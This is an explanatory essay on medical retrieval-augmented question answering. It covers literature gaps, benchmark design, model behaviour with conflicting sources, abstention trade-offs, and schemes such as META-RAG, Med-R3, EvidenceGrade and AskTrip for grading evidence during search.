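A search may return no relevant studies. Kell and colleagues give the example of a 2002 Cochrane review of whether speech and language therapy helps dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles) after a brain injury. In such cases, they want the system to explain that the literature cannot answer the question.

The standard RAG procedure makes this difficult because it always ranks some passages at the top, however irrelevant they are. For this question, they might cover dysarthria in Parkinson's disease, or therapy for people who have lost the ability to find words after a stroke. A language model could easily write a fluent, well-referenced paragraph from them. A minimum similarity score would remove only the least similar passages, because a study of the wrong patients can closely match the question's wording.

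A good answer would state that the search found no relevant studies, and give the places searched and the date. The date matters because a review from 2002 would miss any later trials. The answer should also state that a lack of studies does not show that the therapy is useless. Evidence from similar patients can help if the system labels it as indirect. The system should not estimate how well the therapy works, but the clinician still has to decide whether to refer the patient, and may reasonably refer them if the therapy carries little risk.

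### Answers that depend on the patient or the place

The earlier example of a urinary tract infection lacks details about the patient, not research. Kell and colleagues quote a 2019 guideline from NICE, which produces national health guidelines in the UK. The guideline recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin if the patient's estimated kidney filtration rate is at least 45 ml per minute. The dose is 100 mg in modified-release form twice a day for three days, or 50 mg four times a day if that form is unavailable.

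The system should not refuse to answer here, because there may well be a clear answer for each patient even though the question as typed has none. It can ask for the kidney result or give the recommendation with its conditions. It should withhold a specific dose only when a missing fact could make that dose unsafe and the clinician cannot supply it.

Location matters in their other example, which concerns men on long-term GnRH analogues for prostate cancer. These drugs suppress testosterone and can thin the bones. A clinician in Nottingham asks whether such men should have regular DEXA scans, which measure bone density. The most relevant guideline the system finds comes from a hospital in Wirral, another part of England, where scans may be easier to get. Kell and colleagues propose that the system give the guideline's advice, name the hospital and state that it found no relevant local or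 national guideline. The clinician can then judge whether the advice applies.

### Outcomes that patients value differently

Sometimes the evidence is strong and applies to the patient, but different people would still make different choices. Early breast cancer is a familiar example, though Kell and colleagues do not discuss such a case. In long-running randomized trials, women who had only the tumor removed, followed by radiotherapy, survived about as long as women who had the whole breast removed. Another survival trial would not settle the choice between these treatments, because some women mainly want to keep the breast, while others would rather avoid radiotherapy or worry more about the cancer returning in the same place.

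Simple arithmetic shows how values can reverse a decision. In an invented example, a blood thinner prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Let *v* be how bad a patient considers a bleed compared with a stroke. The net benefit, measured in strokes, is

20 − 10*v*

This is positive if *v* is less than 2. A patient who considers a bleed as bad as a stroke gains the equivalent of 10 strokes prevented per 1,000, while one who considers a bleed three times as bad loses the same amount. Both can reason correctly from the same evidence.

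A good answer gives the numbers for each outcome and identifies the trade-off, as a GRADE panel does when it makes a weak recommendation. The system should not choose for the patient.

### Test questions chosen for their clear answers

For years, the standard tests of medical question answering left out most of these situations. BioASQ, an annual competition that began in 2012, is among the best known. Biomedical experts write the questions, find relevant PubMed articles and compose reference answers, and competing systems try to match them.

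Kell and colleagues wrote that BioASQ had been processed to exclude conflicting papers. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' own account, describes a filter on questions rather than papers. The experts avoided questions that were controversial or had no clear answer in the literature, and discarded any they still could not answer adequately after repeated searches. By 2023 this process had produced 4,721 questions. The filter made scoring easier, but a system could do well without having to recognize a conflict or a gap in the research.

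The organizers later addressed part of this problem. In *BioASQ Synergy* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024), they explained that the main competition looks for questions with "widely accepted answers", which did not suit a new disease. From late 2020 they ran a separate task in which experts asked open questions about COVID-19 and judged the systems' responses over several rounds. The experts considered only 56% of the 256 questions ready to answer from the material found. Some answers, such as the list of available vaccines, also changed during the task.

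*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is simpler still. It takes its research questions from the titles of papers, such as whether giving statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The system receives the paper's abstract without its conclusion and has to give the answer that matches the missing conclusion: yes, no or maybe. "Maybe" allows for an uncertain paper, but each question comes with only one abstract, so the system never has to weigh studies that disagree. If that conclusion overstates the result, the system has to overstate it too to be marked correct.

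Developers still use both tests. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a medical RAG system, used BioASQ's yes/no questions and a version of PubMedQA that withholds the abstract, so that the system has to search for evidence. This is closer to real use, but a system that found a later and better trial with the opposite result would be marked wrong for using it.

In *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed 79 studies published up to February 2023 and rated 85% of them at high risk of bias, mainly because of the questions used. Many questions were unrealistically simple, and only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations. Only two studies ranked articles by strength of evidence, and both found that it improved accuracy. One system resolved conflicting information. The reviewers reported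 that no system displayed a level of confidence in its answers or sources, but they also credited one with communicating uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

The reviewers scored usefulness by the six criteria from 2021, so the scores are low partly because most developers had not been trying to meet those criteria. The review also came too early to cover current products, and is best read as a history of the field before large language models became the usual way to write answers.

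### How models handle conflicting sources

Newer tests put the conflict back in. For *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), researchers collected 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers to one of 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Experts had already established the correct answer to each question from scientific evidence. The models answered yes or no in five situations, with the following accuracy in percent:

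| Model | No page | Correct page only | Incorrect page only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

A single incorrect page made every model less accurate than it was with no page. Since the correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than Llama whenever Llama had both pages. Meditron, a version of the same Llama model with extra medical training, was much less affected by the incorrect page.

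GPT-4o's accuracy was 13.4 points lower when the incorrect page came first than when the same two pages were in the opposite order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) examined this effect in six small open models. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with one order and "no" with the other, and assigned its answer a probability of nearly 100% both times. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the least affected, with an accuracy gap of 2.1 points. In a RAG system, the similarity ranking often sets the order of the passages, so rewording a question could change the answer even if the search returned the same papers.

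*HealthContradict* mostly tests resistance to misinformation, because its questions have a right answer and its sources are web pages. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, used research abstracts instead. They asked five models standard questions about medicines, such as how to take them and what side effects they have, and gave the models PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. The reference answers came from official Australian consumer leaflets, so this test also assumes one right answer.

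The closest test to a real scientific dispute is *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 3,602 questions comes with two to four PubMed abstracts, and reviewers sorted the questions into four groups:

- In 1,440 questions, the findings are compatible.
- In 901, the findings appear to conflict, but differences in the conditions studied explain why.
- In 780, the conflict is real, and the abstracts do not explain it.
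- In 481, the abstracts do not answer the question.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The stronger models usually passed more than 85% of the questions in every group except the real conflicts. For real conflicts, the correct response was to state the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as a limitation. Even when the researchers told the models that the conflict was real and how to handle it, agreement with the reference answer ranged from 4.1% to 33.9%. In 69% of the failures, the model did not settle on a main conclusion, while misreading the abstracts caused 1.5%.

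One question was about a gene variant and the risk of colorectal cancer. Qwen3.6-35B only listed the opposing studies, while Gemini used a meta-analysis among the abstracts to conclude that the variant reduces the risk. Gemini's answer is more useful. Qwen's resembles the paper-by-paper summary that is the first step in vote counting.

But some of the "failures" may have been reasonable. Rat studies disagree about the relationship between a heart hormone and the kidney enzyme renin, with some finding stimulation and others inhibition. The reference answer is inhibition, but a cautious expert might not choose either. The reference answers came from a formula and were then checked by human reviewers. The formula gave reviews a slightly lower starting weight than original research, which reverses the usual evidence hierarchy. Many of the questions also concern laboratory biology rather than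 patient care. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off and Gemini with a minimal amount, so both might do better in normal use.

### When a clinician needs a recommendation

These results give some support to the objection that overviews leave the hardest work to clinicians, who have the least time for it. A clinician with three minutes and a patient waiting has to decide what to do, even if that is nothing, and an overview that lists three conflicting reviews doesn't resolve the conflict for them. Kell and colleagues themselves wrote that clinicians want guidance and not just information.

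The objection is strong when one side has clearly better evidence, because listing both sides then hides a difference the clinician needs to know about. It is much weaker when no relevant study exists, because any recommendation would have to be based on something other than research. For cases between these two, a system can begin with a one-sentence recommendation, so that a busy clinician can stop there, and then explain how certain the evidence is and what would change the advice.

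A simple calculation helps show when to leave the recommendation out. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *b* the benefit if it is right and *h* the harm if it is wrong, both measured against what would happen if the system abstained. Giving the recommendation is worthwhile on average if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as a right one does good, *p* has to be above 75%. The threshold also depends on what the clinician would do without the system. It is higher if a specialist is available to ask, and lower if the alternative is a hurried guess.

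To use such a rule, a system needs a reasonable estimate of *p*, and a model's own confidence is a poor one. Han and colleagues found that when models had only the incorrect page, withholding the least confident answers did not improve accuracy on the rest. They trained a second program to estimate the risk that an answer was confidently wrong, and subtracted this risk from the model's confidence. When the models answered only the top-scoring quarter of the questions, accuracy was 33.4 points higher than with confidence alone. With both pages and the incorrect one first, the gain was 14.4 points. However, the researchers trained a separate program for each situation, and no one using a working system would know in advance that its source was wrong.

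Giving models an explicit option to abstain also helps. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical exam questions with and without that option. Even accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option generally had a much larger effect than removing key facts from the question, while larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

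Too much abstention makes a model less helpful, an effect that Afrasyab (2026) measured in four recent models in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. Afrasyab prompted the models to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not. With this prompt, the share of answers that an AI judge considered unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second AI judge found a reduction only about half as large, and in a sample of cases where the two judges disagreed, physicians agreed with the second.

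On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the same prompt reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. Most of this loss came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, compared with 10 for Grok 4.3, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2 for GPT-5.5. An AI judge scored these diagnoses, and physicians did not check its scores. The study, which Afrasyab's own company funded, tested how models handle missing facts about patients, not gaps in research. Still, GPT-5.5 became less overconfident and lost almost no accuracy, so a system may be able to abstain more often without becoming much less useful.

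When the models held back, the prompt also made their answers more likely to include a request for missing information. These requests appeared in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%, and were often for a particular blood test, scan or detail of the patient's history. A clinician can act on a request like that within the same appointment.

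## The case for grading evidence during the search

A system can take study quality into account and still be as fast as an ordinary search. It scores each paper for the strength of its evidence, ranks papers by both that score and how well they match the question, and shows the clinician how strong the evidence behind the answer is.

Formal appraisal takes too long for a clinician to wait for. The GRADE Working Group (2026) describes a large review of community programs for older adults in which Crocker and colleagues timed their own appraisals. Judging the risk of bias took them an average of 358 minutes per trial, or almost six hours. Formal reviews also cover only a fraction of the questions that come up in practice, as OpenEvidence (2026) pointed out when it launched its grading feature. For the remaining questions, a rough grade is often the only one available.

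A program can also do much of the grading before a clinician asks a question. PubMed already records each article's publication type, and a language model can appraise each paper's methods once. The program needs the question only to judge how well a paper fits a particular patient.

A quality score can be accurate enough for sorting papers but not for showing to clinicians, because mistakes matter less in a ranking than in a displayed grade. If the score is right more often than it is wrong, it will, on average, move sounder papers up the list, and a single error lowers a paper by a few places. But a clinician who sees a wrong "A" next to an answer may act on it.

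### Adding evidence strength to the score

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2007, Demner-Fushman and Lin, in *Answering Clinical Questions with Knowledge-Based and Statistical Techniques*, described a system that re-ranked PubMed results. It took a question in PICO form, picked out the patients, problem, treatments and outcomes in up to 50 abstracts, and gave each abstract a total score:

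total = PICO match + strength of evidence + task match

An exact match on the main problem added 1 point to the score, and a complete mismatch subtracted 1. Each matching patient group or treatment added another point, and the abstract's best outcome sentence added more. The task match used PubMed's index terms to favor papers that fit the type of question, such as papers on treatment for a treatment question.

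The strength of evidence was the sum of three smaller scores:

- **Journal:** 0.6 for a core, high-impact journal such as *JAMA*, and 0 for any other.
- **Study type:** 0.5 for a clinical trial, 0.3 for an observational study (a group that included case reports), −1.5 for a non-clinical publication, and 0 for anything else.
- **Date:** a loss of 0.01 for each year since publication.

By this formula, a new case report in *JAMA* scores 0.9, while a new randomized trial in a minor journal scores 0.5. Being a trial rather than a case report adds only 0.2 points, a third of the 0.6 points added by appearing in *JAMA* rather than the minor journal. The 0.2 points are also few compared with those for matching the question, so study type mainly affected the ranking of papers that matched about equally well.

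Demner-Fushman and Lin tested the system on 26 clinical questions not used during development. On average, 28% of PubMed's first ten results were relevant, compared with 68% after re-ranking. The share that contained an answer rose from 7% to 20%. PubMed was a weak baseline because it then listed the newest papers first. With a much simpler program, which counted words shared with the question and gave more weight to those in outcome sentences, 48% of the first ten results were relevant. Demner-Fushman, a physician, wrote each PubMed query by hand, which took about 40 minutes per question.

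Two other doctors then judged short answers that the system extracted from the top five abstracts for each of the 24 development questions. One doctor found that 37% of the answers from the re-ranked list directly answered the question, compared with 27% from PubMed's original list. The other doctor's figures were 31% and 18%.

None of these tests measured whether the system found better evidence. Demner-Fushman and Lin asked the doctors to judge only relevance, and hid the journal names and evidence grades from them. A ranking would have scored the same whether it put a badly flawed trial or a sound one first. The results are good evidence for matching papers to questions by PICO, but provide little evidence for or against the strength-of-evidence score.

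The system also displayed a letter grade for each paper. In one example, a clinician asks whether acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen is better at reducing fever in children. The system answers that ibuprofen lowered temperature more and for longer, and grades the evidence A. That evidence is a randomized trial with 37 children. The system based the grade on the publication type in PubMed's record, which does not reflect the trial's size or conduct. Demner-Fushman and Lin called such a grade the "potential highest level" of evidence, but a busy reader would probably assume that the trial itself had been assessed.

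### Having a language model appraise the papers

A language model can read an abstract for signs of quality that the publication type leaves out. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, built this into a ranking method with steps loosely modeled on a meta-analysis. For each question, their system retrieves 15 articles from a collection of about four million PubMed records. It then does the following:

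1. It scores each article's reliability. The publication type earns 1 to 7 points, and a recent date earns up to one more. A language model then answers three questions about the study's methods, covering matters such as randomization, blinding and missing data.
2. It checks whether the articles agree. For each possible answer, a language model labels every article as supporting it, opposing it or irrelevant to it. The system removes an article if it causes too much of the disagreement and also has a low reliability score.
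3. It compares the patients, treatment and outcome in each remaining article with those in the question, and combines the results into a score for fit.
4. It ranks the articles by reliability² × fit, and passes the top one to four to the language model that writes the answer.

The agreement step applies the random-effects formula from meta-analysis to labels instead of measured effects, counting "support" as 1 and "oppose" as 0. Most of the papers do not report a standard error, so every article gets the same variance. As a result, large trials have no more influence than small ones, as in vote counting.

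The earlier example of four flawed studies in favor of a drug and one large, sound trial against it shows how this can go wrong. Let the variance for each article be 0.1, which gives each a weight of 10. The average label is 0.8, and the disagreement is

*Q* = 10 × (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) = 8

With five articles, the variance between studies is (8 − 4) / 40 = 0.1. Removing the sound trial leaves four studies that agree completely, so the variance falls to zero and the method attributes all of the disagreement to that trial. Removing any one of the flawed studies raises the variance to 0.15, so the method attributes none of the disagreement to them. It therefore keeps the four flawed studies whatever their reliability scores, but keeps the sound trial only if its score is above the cutoff.

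The final ranking can still correct this. If the sound trial has a reliability score of 8, the other four have 5, and all five fit the patient equally well, squaring the reliability scores gives 64 against 25, so the sound trial ranks first. But this depends on the language model detecting that doctors steered sicker patients into the comparison group, and abstracts seldom include that information.

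Sun and colleagues tested the method on five-option multiple-choice questions. Their largest test ran five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 5,000 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | No papers | Randomly chosen papers | Papers the model chose | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
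| 0.5 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.5 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| 7 | 50.6 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| 14 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| 32 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

Every model did worse with randomly chosen papers than with none, which fits what Kim and colleagues found for ordinary retrieval. With papers chosen by META-RAG, the two largest models scored about 2.5 points higher than they did without papers, while two of the smaller ones gained almost nothing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still did better without papers. The gains are modest, and they are slightly inflated because each score with papers is the best of four runs with different numbers of papers. The results still show that the choice of papers matters, since META-RAG scored 1 to 5 points higher than either of the other ways of choosing them.

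The much larger headline gain, "up to 11.4%", matches a smaller test in which Llama-3-8B scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with randomly chosen papers. Llama scored 38.7% without any papers, so META-RAG's gain over no retrieval was 5.3 points. The figures for randomly chosen papers also need checking, because Sun and colleagues report identical figures for Llama on two different sets of questions.

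The researchers removed the steps one at a time to see what each contributed. Llama's score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability scores, to 38.7% without the agreement check, and to 34.7% without the score for fit to the patient. The reliability scores, which grade study quality, mattered least. Removing them lowered the score by about 12 questions in 300, which could be chance. Fit mattered most, perhaps because exam questions describe a patient in detail.

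Strong models already score so high on this exam that any retrieval method has little room to improve their scores. Sun and colleagues noted that GPT-4o-mini scored over 90% on some of their questions without papers. In September 2026, an OpenEvidence model scored 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A useful test of evidence grading would need questions on which good and bad studies support different answers, and an exam with settled answers has few of those.

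### Rewarding a model for finding stronger sources

Another approach is to teach the model to search for strong evidence. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Med-R3* with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and a program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn the highest reward. They trained the model in three stages, using about 10,500 questions, mostly from medical exams.

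The first stage rewards sound reasoning, correct answers and running at least three searches. The evidence scale is used only in the second stage. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns each document a level from 1 (most credible) to 6 (least credible), and the quality reward is the average of 7 minus the level across the returned documents. If a search returns documents at levels 1, 2 and 6, the reward is (6 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 4. A query that returned only the first two would earn 5.5, so the model learns to word its searches to avoid weak sources.

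The second stage combines this quality reward with rewards for answering correctly, following the right format and using the search results. The third stage rewards only the answer and the format, so nothing preserves the model's preference for strong sources unless it helps the model answer exam questions correctly.

Such a preference could matter because the model searches a mixed collection of 600,000 papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries and only 10,000 guidelines. With this training, the open model Qwen3-8B outscored GPT-4o-mini by 12.22%, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B outscored it by 16.31%. Those gains come from the whole training method, so we can't tell how much the evidence scale added. A clinician using the model also wouldn't see a grade, because the scale affects only how the model learned to search.

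### Grades that clinicians can see

Products have moved in the same direction. OpenEvidence used to mark its references with simpler labels. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains three of them: "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research", which was for papers less than a year old. None of these reflects how the researchers conducted the study, so a case report published last month in *The Lancet* could receive all three.

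EvidenceGrade, which the company launched on 10 July 2026, is much closer to what reviewers do. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, described the steps in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first classifies the question to determine whether it is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. A model trained for the purpose weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are across sources, and how directly they apply to the question. The clinician sees a single letter:

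| Grade | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-run prospective cohorts, or a current guideline with a strong recommendation |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest size, surrogate outcomes or observational evidence on a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
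| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

Grading evidence by what is "achievable for the question" improves on a fixed evidence hierarchy. Researchers can't randomize people to smoke, so a system that reserved its top grade for trials would mark down the best possible evidence on smoking. Including guidelines in grade A is harder to defend, because a panel sometimes has good reason to make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for instance when the alternative is likely to be fatal. GRADE keeps the strength of a recommendation separate from the certainty of the evidence for this reason.

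Nadler did not say whether the scores also change which papers the answer uses. If they do not, EvidenceGrade flags weak evidence for clinicians but does not replace it with stronger evidence.

A high grade does not mean that the answer is right. OpenEvidence describes its grading feature as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers". A language model can misread an excellent trial, and its answer would still get an A.

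AskTrip, the question-answering tool of the medical evidence search engine Trip Database, deals with this by scoring the two separately. Trip Database's *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (2025) explained an earlier scheme that sorted references into four categories, with sources such as up-to-date national guidelines at the top. By October, according to Trip Database's *AskTrip upgrade* (2025), the tool's quality score balanced study design, recency and relevance. The tool also began to search elsewhere automatically when Trip's own collection did not have enough evidence.

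The AskTrip Answer Score followed in 2026. It rates evidence strength from 1 to 3, based on study type, consistency and directness, and lowers the rating for trials, reviews and guidelines with poor methods. A second rating, also from 1 to 3, covers whether the answer addresses the question, represents the evidence faithfully and avoids overstating certainty.

In an example from Trip Database, a user asked whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The closest article covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so the evidence scored 1. The answer scored 3 because it explained what salicylic acid does to the skin and said that no study had compared the two products. A single combined score would have hidden either how weak the evidence was or how good the answer was.

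Trip planned to release the score in early May 2026, and it was in use by late summer. The live version included a combined rating, shown in color. In September, Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) announced that the company had removed the combined rating because users had pointed out that the colors could look reassuring even when the evidence was limited. The two separate ratings remain, in a plainer design.

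Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. OpenEvidence's release and Fierce Healthcare's report give no figures on how often EvidenceGrade's letter grades match those of trained reviewers, and Trip's posts give none for its scores. The most detailed list of EvidenceGrade's weaknesses is in *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, published by iatroX, a competitor, which attributes most of the points to OpenEvidence's own account. OpenEvidence calls the feature "a starting point" and a complement to formal reviews. These descriptions show that evidence can be graded in real time, but they don't show that the grades are right.

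### One question from search to answer

The invented pneumonia drug from earlier shows how these parts might work together. A clinician asks, "Does this drug prevent death in pneumonia?" The program classifies this as a question it can grade because it concerns a treatment and a measurable outcome, whereas it would not grade a request for a referral letter. It then fills in the PICO elements as adults in hospital with pneumonia, the drug, placebo, and death within 30 days.

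Next the program retrieves 50 papers, where an ordinary system might stop at ten, so that it doesn't miss good studies that use different words. It removes retracted papers and groups those with the same trial registration number. It then gives each remaining paper three scores between 0 and 1 and ranks the papers by the product of their scores.

| Paper | Match to wording | Reliability | Fit to patient | Product |
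|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of trials A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Trial A | 0.84 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Cohort study | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Trial in children | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Case report | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The review now ranks first, and the case report, which an ordinary search would put first, ranks last. The language model receives the top three papers, with a note that the review already includes trial A.

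The answer might read: "The drug may prevent about 24 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the true figure could be as low as 3. The largest trial had a flaw that may exaggerate the benefit." Human reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty under GRADE. EvidenceGrade's definitions would allow either B or C, depending on whether the flaw and the wide interval count as "notable" or "serious" limitations. EvidenceGrade's four letters don't correspond to GRADE's four levels, but a clinician who knows GRADE could easily read a B as "moderate".

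### Several outcomes under one letter

The clinician will also want to know about harms. Suppose the three trials show clearly that the drug causes nausea, but only a few case reports suggest that it damages the liver. Under GRADE, the certainty would be high for nausea, low for deaths and very low for liver damage. A single letter grade for the whole answer would misrepresent at least two of these. If the grade is a B, the clinician may think the link to liver damage is well established, or assume that good trials have ruled out serious liver damage when the trials were too small to detect it.

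The problem gets worse as answers get longer. iatroX notes that a single answer often combines claims about diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and safety, which GRADE would appraise separately.

A developer can correct this fault in the display by attaching a grade to each main claim. The answer about the pneumonia drug would then have three short lines, each with its own rating. That takes more computing and more screen space, but a clinician can still read it in a few seconds. If there is room for only one grade, the system could follow the usual GRADE practice and show the lowest rating among the outcomes that matter most to the decision. That would understate the quality of the evidence on nausea, but it would not make a few case reports about the liver look as reliable as the trials. Trip's experience with its colored rating suggests that users notice when a summary is more reassuring than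 the evidence behind it.

### Grading papers or grading the evidence as a whole

GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together, whereas a ranking needs a score for each paper, so scoring papers individually is a reasonable way to rank them. But turning those scores into a grade for the evidence as a whole can mislead, because the system may have retrieved only part of that evidence. Suppose eight trials have tested a drug, and three found a benefit while five found none. If the search returns only the three, their results will look consistent, a pooled estimate may look precise, and the system could give an A to a drug that showed no benefit in most of its trials.

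The search can itself produce this kind of agreement. Avigad and colleagues found that retrievers are biased towards expected answers, so the top passages may agree partly because of how the program chose them. A filter like META-RAG's adds to the problem by removing some of the papers that disagree. A system should therefore assess agreement before it removes any papers, because agreement measured afterwards would reflect the filter. iatroX adds that negative studies are sometimes harder to retrieve, and that a meta-analysis may include trials that the same answer also cites separately.

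Evidence from a single study can still be graded. According to a reviewer's question on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, Cochrane requires a GRADE assessment even for outcomes that rest on one study. But Cochrane's reviewers have searched widely enough to be fairly confident that no other study exists, while a program that has read only the top 15 passages may have missed others.

A quick grade can describe the papers the system found, and its label should make that clear. Trip's current wording does this well, because its rating covers the strength and relevance of "the evidence found". A system could add the number of studies and where and when it searched. Where a published review has rated the outcome with GRADE, the system should show that rating and its date alongside its own.

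### When the only relevant study is a weak one

A strict filter would remove case reports before the search began. This would do little harm for most questions about common treatments. But a case report may be the only relevant paper on a rare disease or an unusual drug interaction, and without it the clinician would find either nothing or a better study of a different topic.

Ranking without a filter avoids this only if quality does not count for too much. META-RAG's formula squares reliability. A case report with a reliability score of 2 might describe exactly the clinician's problem, while a large trial with a score of 8 barely addresses it. The squares are 4 and 64, so the trial ranks first unless the case report fits the patient more than 16 times as well. Only one to four papers go to the language model, so a few such trials could push the case report out entirely. In Demner-Fushman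 and Lin's formula, by contrast, a trial's advantage of 0.2 points could not outweigh a case report's extra point for matching the right drug, so the relevant paper would usually stay on top.

A safer design first keeps only the papers that concern the right patients, treatment and outcome, and then ranks those by quality. If only a case report passes the first test, the clinician will still see it, marked with a D or an equivalent low grade. If a sound trial also passes, it will rank above the case report. Judging relevance correctly is therefore very important, because a program that defines the right patients too narrowly will discard a useful trial and leave only the case report.

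A finding with a low grade can still matter to a clinician. Three case reports of liver failure in patients taking the pneumonia drug would be weak evidence, but a doctor treating someone with liver disease would want to see them. The doctor might reasonably choose another drug, especially if one works about as well.

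## The case for answering only from expert reviews and guidelines

For many questions, experts have already appraised the evidence in a systematic review or guideline. Grading papers during a search is a faster, rougher version of the same work. On this view, software should find the review or guideline, report it accurately, and leave primary studies (individual trials and observational studies) to people trained to appraise them.

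Answering only from expert reviews and guidelines would avoid many of the failures described so far, such as spin and duplicate papers, because reviewers work from full texts rather than a handful of abstracts. The language model only has to choose the recommendation that fits the patient and restate it without changing its meaning. Its mistakes are also easier to catch, because a clinician can compare an answer with one paragraph of a guideline in seconds but can't check a summary of ten trials during an appointment.

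### What publishers and guideline bodies say

UpToDate is a reference work in which specialists summarize the evidence on about 10,000 clinical topics. Its AI version, UpToDate Expert AI, writes answers only from those topics. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, a white paper from March 2026, describes how these topics are edited. When an important study appears, authors and specialty editors revise the topic, other experts review it, an editor checks the GRADE rating, and the group agrees on the final text. In Wolters Kluwer's *Reimagine trust for today's healthcare with UpToDate Expert AI* (2025), chief medical officer Peter Bonis says clinicians can check each response against the UpToDate text it came from.

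Medical societies have built similar tools from their own guidelines. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) launched its Guidelines Assistant in May 2025. In The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO® Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*, ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, said that a panel beside each answer shows the original guideline with the supporting sentences highlighted. When the guidelines don't cover a question, he said, the tool's job is "to say we don't have an answer". The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) also restricts its chatbot, ESC Chat, to its own current guidelines. ESC Chat is certified under the EU's medical device rules, according to Association Executives' *European Society of Cardiology's ESC Chat earns EU certification*, but the ESC still tells doctors not to base treatment on its answers alone.

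In *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* (2026), Cochrane's chief executive, Karla Soares-Weiser, argues more broadly that chatbots search the internet unsystematically and can lose trustworthy information among misinformation, whereas systematic reviews "let us know what we don't know". She does not propose barring software from using primary studies, so her argument supports using reviews first more than using them alone.

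All these organizations have an interest in the outcome because they produce the sources they want clinicians to rely on. They also disagree about what to do when the evidence is limited. ASCO's tool is supposed to decline to answer, while UpToDate's experts give recommendations "even when the evidence isn't clear". A clinician who has to act may well prefer UpToDate's policy, but the advice then depends largely on expert opinion, and that needs to be clear in the answer.

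### How a guideline-first search works

A guideline-first system sorts its sources into tiers and searches a lower tier only when the one above has no answer. Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical questions in primary care*, did this by hand. They searched three curated references first (BMJ Best Practice, DynaMed and UpToDate), then guidelines, then short appraised summaries of reviews and of single studies, then full systematic reviews, and finally primary studies. They stopped searching if they had not found an answer after 30 minutes.

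Software could follow the same procedure in five steps:

1. It puts the question in PICO form and adds details that could change the advice, such as the patient's age, kidney function and country.
2. It searches only the top tier.
3. It checks whether any recommendation it finds applies to this patient, treatment and setting.
4. If one applies, it answers from that recommendation. Otherwise it moves down a tier and repeats the check.
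5. It links each claim in the answer to the exact passage that supports it, and shows the document's version and date.

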